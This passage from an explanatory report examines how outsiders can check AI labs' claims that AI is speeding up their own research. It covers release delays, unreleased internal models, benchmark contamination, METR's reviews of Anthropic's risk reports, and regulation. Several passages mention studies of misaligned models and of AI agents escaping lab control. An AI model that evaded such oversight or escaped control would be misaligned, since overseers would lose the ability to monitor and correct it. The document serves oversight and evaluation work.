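| A | July, year 1 | 122.5 | 6 months | January, year 2 | |
| B | January, year 2 | 130 | 6 months | July, year 2 | 15 points a year |
| C | July, year 2 | 137.5 | 3 months | October, year 2 | 30 points a year |
| D | January, year 3 | 145 | 3 months | April, year 3 | 15 points a year |

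When model C comes out, the pace seems to have doubled, although the research is no faster than before. The general rule is

apparent pace = true pace / (1 + change in the delay per unit of time)

Between B and C, the delay fell by three months while the lab worked for six. The delay therefore changed by −0.5 months per month of work, and the apparent pace is 15 / (1 − 0.5) = 30 points a year. If the delay had grown by three months instead, the pace would have seemed to drop to 10. A growing delay can hide a real acceleration, because with that same growth a true pace of 22.5 would look like 15.

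A shrinking release delay can't make progress look faster for long, because no lab can release a model before finishing it. By model D the apparent pace is back to 15 points a year, but the line stays 3.75 points higher than before because every model now comes out three months sooner. A single jump in capability would produce the same pattern.

A shorter delay before release could explain at most part of the jump at Mythos Preview. The model was 5.8 points above a trend line that rose 13.6 points a year, so Anthropic would have had to cut its delay by about five months to produce the whole jump. Staff had an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its release, so the delay for Opus 4.6 would have been about six and a half months. Opus 4.6 would then have been ready in July 2025, which is hard to believe because Anthropic released the weaker Opus 4.5 that November.

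The delays on record in 2026 are also similar, at 42 days for Mythos Preview and at least 47 for Mythos 5.2. Five days of progress at the old pace is 0.2 points. Delays may have been much longer in earlier years, which these two cases don't cover. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later. If the typical delay had fallen from seven months to six weeks by April 2026, that would account for only about 2 of the 14 points a year in the recent public trend.

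Outsiders can also infer a minimum delay from how long external testers had a model before its release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists such durations, collected from public sources with the help of an AI model. Many developers never disclosed how long the testing took, so the list may not be representative.

Release delays can change for reasons that have little to do with research. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that labs recoup much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Safety concerns can lengthen delays. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

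The result also depends on what counts as a release. On 7 April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The general public first got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview, but it came four months after Opus 4.6 instead of two. If you count only general releases and keep the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the slope ratio falls from about 3.6 to at most 2.3.

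Dating models by their first internal use would avoid some of these problems, but a model keeps changing until its release. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its April card on the final version of Mythos Preview, so dating those scores to 24 February would credit the early version with later improvements.

### Models the public never sees

A lab may never release its strongest model. Anthropic used its unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

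Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be private because it is highly specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues more generally that a company has every reason to guard a system that meaningfully accelerates research, so some of the most important systems may never be released.

Missing models make the public frontier too low, but they distort the measured pace only if the hidden lead changes. Suppose a lab's best internal model starts 2 points ahead of its best public one. If both improve by 14 points over the next year, the public trend shows the right pace. If the internal model instead gains 20 points while the public one gains 14, the lead grows to 8 points and the public trend misses almost a third of the progress. When the lab releases its best model, the public frontier jumps by those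 8 points at once, even though the lab's internal progress was steady.

So far, the known gap on the capability index is small. Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, although Mowshowitz suspects that this lead understates its ability because Anthropic may not have given it a full set of general skills. The gap could widen quickly if AI speeds up research. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a large gap would make AI capabilities more likely to outpace society's ability to understand and react to them.

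Analysts with access to internal scores can make the opposite error. If they add unreleased models for recent months but not for earlier years, they compare a recent internal frontier with an earlier public one. If the internal models led by about 1.5 points over the second half of a one-year period, this mismatch would raise the later slope by less than 2 points a year and the slope ratio by roughly 0.1. That is too little to produce METR's estimate of 1.9 by itself.

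A lab also decides which of its released models belong to the frontier. When Opus 5 came out, its AECI was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured, 0.8 points above Mythos 5's. Anthropic called the two statistically indistinguishable and left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation. Including Opus 5 would have lowered the slope ratio slightly, because the gain was so small after three to seven weeks. In this case readers could see the decision, and it was defensible given the error bars.

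### Training towards the tests

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so the model can reproduce an answer from that data instead of working it out. Developers can also train on tasks that resemble a benchmark, or keep the training methods that produce the best scores on the benchmarks they watch. Scores then rise faster than general ability, even if nobody intended to cheat.

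As with release delays, inflating every model's score by the same amount, say 3 points, doesn't change the slope of the trend line. But if the inflation grows from 1 point to 5 within a year, true progress of 14 points looks like 18, which is about 1.3 times the true slope. Conversely, a developer that starts filtering test questions out of its training data may seem to slow down while its models improve as fast as before.

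Some of the best recent evidence comes from comparing public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs WeirdML, uses nine public and eight private benchmarks. Open models are those that anyone can download, and closed models are available only through their developer's service. For each benchmark, the team set a series of score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each one and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's closed model o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 crossed them 4.3 months later.

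Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its public index, which is at the low end of the range for public benchmarks. The WeirdML team suspects that developers of open models fail to filter out all the benchmark data, train towards the tests, or both.

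The difference of about four months equals almost 5 points at the recent pace. It measures how much more the public tests favour open models than closed ones, not the total inflation for any developer. Some of the difference may have other causes. To protect their questions, evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. Some of the private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, and the organisers of ARC-AGI have to send its questions to the companies whose models they test. Both kinds of access would tend to inflate closed models' scores and make the private gap look too large.

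The two sets of benchmarks show the same trend, which is the most useful finding for measuring acceleration. In both, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, although the public tests understated its size by almost half.

Training towards the tests seems to be a smaller problem among closed frontier models. Ho and colleagues found little sign of it when they compared benchmarks that labs advertise with ones they don't. However, their comparison covered models up to 2025, and the practice may have increased since. METR's doubts about the NanoGPT contest, for instance, concern models from 2026.

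### Are a lab's private tests safer?

The private benchmarks in the WeirdML team's comparison mostly belong to independent evaluators such as METR, but the AECI relies on tests that belong to the developer.

When a developer keeps its test questions secret, they can't enter the training data through the web. Anthropic describes one of its biology tests as uncontaminated for this reason. But a lab's staff can check their own tests every day and use the results to decide which version of a model to keep, which inflates scores even if no question leaks.

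If a lab trains ten equally capable versions of a model and measures each with a random error of about 1 point, the best score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. With 100 versions, it will be about 2.5 points too high. If better AI tools let the lab try 100 versions instead of ten, its index would therefore rise by about 1 point without any improvement in ability. An outside test that the lab did not use to choose the best version would not show this rise.

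The real effect depends on how Anthropic chooses between versions, which outsiders don't know. When all the versions take the same tests, their errors overlap, which makes the effect smaller than in the example. The WeirdML team thinks private benchmarks also suffer from training towards the tests, because developers train on the kinds of checkable tasks that benchmarks tend to contain, but that they suffer less than public ones. That seems right for tests held by independent evaluators. With a lab's own tests, leakage inflates scores less but selection inflates them more, and there is no good public estimate of which difference is larger.

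### Incentives in both directions

A lab that appears to be progressing quickly is more attractive to customers and investors. But if it concludes that AI has dramatically accelerated its research, it may have to adopt stricter safeguards or delay a release. The April card for Mythos Preview includes statements that serve both interests. It describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores and concludes that the model does not cross the threshold for automated research. Both statements can be true, because the threshold also depends on what caused the gains.

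Labs can depart from their commitments. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a lab's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the lab would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects labs to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically falls short.

These incentives are a reason to check a lab's figures, but they don't show that the figures are biased, since a company with honest analysts would have the same incentives. They also push in opposite directions, so we can't infer from them whether an estimate is likely to be too high or too low. For example, when Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation, the ratio stayed slightly higher, which made its models appear to be improving faster but also brought them closer to the threshold.

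Anthropic has also published findings that don't obviously serve its interests. In August, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and said it was less confident about automated research than in earlier reports. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, was impressed by how much alarming information Anthropic disclosed voluntarily, provided the company is not silently omitting the worst of it. Disclosing some unwelcome results makes deliberate distortion less likely but doesn't rule out selective omission.

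### The reasons for secrecy

Anthropic said it removed some passages from its public report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6 because they would have directly increased the risk of misuse, and others because they would have revealed commercially sensitive or proprietary information without enough benefit to the public. Technical employees could read the full text, and Anthropic planned to share it with some external reviewers.

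Labs withhold measures of research speed mainly because of competition. The July card for Opus 5 says that Anthropic publishes only limited information about them "for competitive reasons", and the September card says that many of Anthropic's leading indicators are too sensitive for the public version of the risk report. Rivals could learn which methods work from the details of a research advance. A separate reason to withhold benchmark questions is that they could leak into training data if published.

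These are good reasons to withhold research methods and test questions. They are less convincing reasons to withhold basic facts about the measurement, such as how many of the tests involve coding, which tests each model took, or when staff first used each model. Rivals would learn little from those facts, but outsiders could use them to estimate several of the errors described here.

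## How outsiders check a lab's figures

Anthropic withholds most of the data behind its index, but anyone can check the results by recalculating the trend from public scores. Evaluators can also test a model before its release or, if the company agrees, study evidence it does not publish.

### Recalculating the trend from public scores

When outsiders converted Claude Mythos Preview's AECI score to the public scale, they got about 161 points, which Todd reported was on the industry's trend. On Anthropic's own chart, however, the model was 5.8 points above the old trend line.

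Both can be true because the public line follows the best models from any company, while Anthropic's follows only Claude models. The table compares each model's score on the public index with Epoch AI's industry-wide trend line on the model's release date.

| Model | Release | Score | Industry trend line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.97 | 154.31 | −4.3 |
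| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 154.98 | 157.14 | −2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.73 | 161.49 | −3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 161.95 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.06 | 163.12 | −2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.59 | 163.70 | −2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | About +6 |

Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below the industry's line in February. To score 161 in April, Anthropic had to gain 6 points in two months, a jump by its own standards, while the industry's line rose by 2.4. That score would have been only about 1.5 points above the line, well within Epoch AI's 90% range for a new frontier model.

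The choice of tests may also explain part of the difference. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while the top of the public index depends more on mathematics.

Todd had also heard that the converted score was slightly too high because Anthropic had supposedly anchored its scale to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June version. Anthropic names the June version in its description, but outsiders can't rule out a mix-up without seeing the fit. A mix-up would matter because the two versions are 4.3 points apart on the public index.

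Fable 5, the first widely available model of the Mythos class, allowed a better check in June because Epoch AI could score it from public results without anyone having to convert Anthropic's figures. Its score did not depart from the public trend.

Outsiders can also use public scores to check whether Anthropic itself sped up, without relying on the company's private tests. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Opus 4.5, its models gained 14 points a year on the public index. From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, they gained 23 points a year, 1.7 times as much. Putting the break at Opus 4.6 instead gives a ratio of 1.4. Each of these rates is based on two models, and the error bars on Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 are consistent with a later rate anywhere from 12 to 33 points a year.

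Later scores support the same conclusion. Bogaart and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November, which means Anthropic's scores rose by about 27 points a year from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. However, the two scores come from different versions of the index, and updates to the index can change a score by a couple of points. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but the 23 October *Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put it at 166. If Fable 5's score also rose by 2 points, Anthropic's pace since June falls to about 23 points a year.

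Recalculation can't show whether Anthropic's private tests are sound, how good its unreleased models are, or why its pace changed.

### Testing a model before its release

METR tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5 through Anthropic's API. It used 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them centred on research, to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. METR called the evaluation preliminary, and Anthropic published an excerpt from the findings in its June system card.

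Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. It sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it showed poor judgment about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most.

METR couldn't set an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities by testing alone, and said it would have to develop more hard tasks to do so. To show that a model lacks an ability, a tester needs tasks that require the ability and that the model fails. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

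METR also found its results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. However, with only 38 tasks, it is hard to tell an ordinary step from a doubled pace. Suppose Mythos Preview would solve half of the tasks, and the log-odds of success rise by 0.1 per index point. Mythos 5 came out 63 days later. At Anthropic's old pace, it would gain 2.3 points and solve about 21 tasks. At twice that pace, it would gain 4.7 points and solve about 23. Either count could shift by about three depending on which tasks METR happened to pick. Giving both models the same tasks cancels some of this noise, but METR compared Mythos 5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which could make the step look larger than it was.

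METR's judgement also relied on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, so it wasn't fully independent. Anthropic cited the test as consistent with its conclusion that Mythos 5 was on the expected trend line. That is accurate, but the test would probably also have been consistent with moderately faster progress. METR said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the company.

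### Reviewing evidence the lab does not publish

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the argument relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. METR reviewed this part of the report and published its findings in May.

METR saw the survey questions, summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, some results from internal monitoring of research speed, and an internal review of the report. Anthropic also shared capability scores and examples of the model's mistakes. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this evidence suggested a lower risk, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company to conclude that the risk was very low.

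Respondents to the survey judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so that answer could mean 1% or 45%.

The wording may also have encouraged low estimates. Anthropic told participants that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in its safety policy that called for stricter safeguards. The key question was in a table with a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". After the survey, Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers had implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

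METR considered the sample size a minor problem. If the 16 participants were a random sample of staff and none of them thought the model met the threshold, up to 17% of all staff could still think it did, at 95% confidence. Anthropic reported that no participant thought so, but one had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person was clearly answering a different question. If this person had said yes, the upper limit would rise to 26%.

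Anthropic had tried to show that AI could not fully automate research. METR's broadest criticism was that AI could still speed up progress dramatically. It might, for example, run all the experiments and write all the code while people still chose the direction.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's original evidence. It agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research.

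METR published two versions of its review. In the original, METR called the missing answer a significant issue and noted, as a minor one, that Anthropic had left the word "modest" out of its description of the improvements. METR dropped both points from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct them. The other criticisms and the overall judgement are the same, and METR recommends reading the original.

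### The review of the August report

Anthropic published another *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an external review but had not yet done so. METR examined the section on automated research during its stay at Anthropic and published the results on 5 November.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

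Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR read in the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. Yet it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

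The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate, but a reader couldn't tell whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97. Only someone with the private figures could find this problem.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic's overall pace is the deepest outside check so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

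METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around its AECI estimate of 1.9, presumably because the interval covers only some of the uncertainty.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Some of the difference may also come from Anthropic catching up with the industry, which would raise its own ratio more than the industry's. Anthropic's frontier was several points behind the industry's in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's scores.

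METR also tried to explain the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and the pace without that added help would be about 1.2. METR considered its 80% guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

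Outsiders can't retrace how METR reached these numbers. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Other analysts who saw the evidence might therefore reach different estimates. Because much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, even full publication would not show how much faster models are improving at less well-defined work.

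### How independent the evaluators are

METR has worked for Anthropic under different terms, and in these three reviews the deepest access came with the most redactions.

| Review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | The report, extra documents and answers to questions | Could redact or veto | None |
| August report, misalignment | The internal version of the report only | Could redact or veto | None |
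| Pace of progress, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms of the misalignment review. METR had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and expected the terms to be different in future.

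In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing in effect that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff.

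These weaknesses in the arrangement are serious, but they don't show that METR's findings are biased in Anthropic's favour. METR criticised the February report's main argument, and in November it published a higher estimate than Anthropic had. The dependence on access is harder to dismiss, because an evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, and readers can't see what the evaluator left out.

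Assessing several companies together can reduce the dependence on any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside labs escape control. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. A similar study of research speed could compare labs, although the data would be more commercially sensitive.

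### What the law requires

California, New York and the EU have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of these laws requires a lab to publish a capability trend or a measure of how much AI speeds up the lab's research.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that covers internal use of their models, and a report whenever they deploy a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. An unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2 could appear in such a summary, but the public would not see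 the summary. The law lets labs redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

Anthropic says in its February report that it handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so outsiders can't rely on its risk reports to learn what the state receives.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives labs 72 hours instead of 15 days to report serious safety incidents.

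The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 training operations, and must assess the serious risks of the most capable models. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice also estimate when a model will reach the next level of risk. This estimate is the closest any of the three comes to a capability forecast, but it doesn't require a trend line. The Act largely exempts research done before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a model that a lab uses only for its own work.

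### Ways to allow checking without full publication

Labs could let outsiders check much more without revealing their research methods or test questions. The remedies below solve different problems.

| Remedy | Problem it would solve | Problem it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the fit without the test questions | Nobody outside can test the effect of the benchmark mix, the sparse link to public scores or the breakpoint | The scores themselves could be wrong |
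| Run a shared set of tests at every lab | Scores from different labs are not comparable | Labs may train towards the tests, which also saturate |
| Release internal completion dates after a delay | Changing release delays distort the pace | Models keep changing after their first internal use |
| Let third parties hold the tests | Labs can choose between model versions using the same tests they report | Evaluators need money, staff and access |
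| Fix the method in advance | Analysts can choose the method after seeing the result | A method chosen early may suit later models badly |

Anthropic could publish the fit with each benchmark's name replaced by a code and a general label, such as "coding". Outsiders could then remove all the coding tests, refit the scores and see whether the bend remained. Rivals would learn roughly where Claude models are strong, but not how Anthropic achieved it.

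Anthropic could take a smaller step, revealing even less, by publishing each frontier model's score from all 100 of the refits behind its error bars. Suppose two models each have an error bar of ±4 points. If their errors are independent, the error bar on the gap between them is ±5.7 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is only ±2.5 points, and a gain of 4 points would be clear. Outsiders currently can't tell which case applies. Epoch AI changed its method partly to allow direct comparisons between models, as Barry explains.

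A shared set of tests can show whether any lab has sped up only if every lab uses the same settings and also tests its older models. Without results from older models, the tests would show only who is ahead today.

Completion dates would be less sensitive after, say, six months, when competitors have already seen the released model. A lab could record the dates and scores in a file, immediately publish a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from the file's contents), and release the file later. Anyone could then recalculate the code and confirm that nothing had changed. This would not prove that the original entries were right, so an evaluator would still have to check some of them against internal records.

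Third parties could also check the quality of the tests. In October, Epoch AI reported that it had reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four. Outsiders can't review a lab's private tests this way. If an independent organisation held the questions, it could fix errors and replace leaked questions. But it would need a way to run the tests without the lab storing the questions, since the most capable models usually run on the lab's own computers.

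Fixing the method in advance matters because reasonable choices can give very different answers. METR's ratios ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Anthropic's first three from 1.86 to 4.3. Suppose each of three breakpoints had a 14% chance of a false alarm, the lowest rate Ho and colleagues found. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 36%. Results from the same data are not fully independent, so the actual chance would be lower, but still above 14%. A lab could name its benchmarks, breakpoint and rule for choosing frontier models before it scores the next model. If it later found a bug, it could publish the result both with and without the correction.

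Finding the cause of a speed-up would still require confidential evidence, such as interviews, compute records and details of research advances. A second evaluator would help most here, because if two teams studied the same private data independently, the difference between their estimates would show how much the answer depends on judgement. Brinsa writes that most of the METR staff on the November assessment thought Anthropic's pace had about doubled, so the evidence may not have persuaded everyone even within one team.
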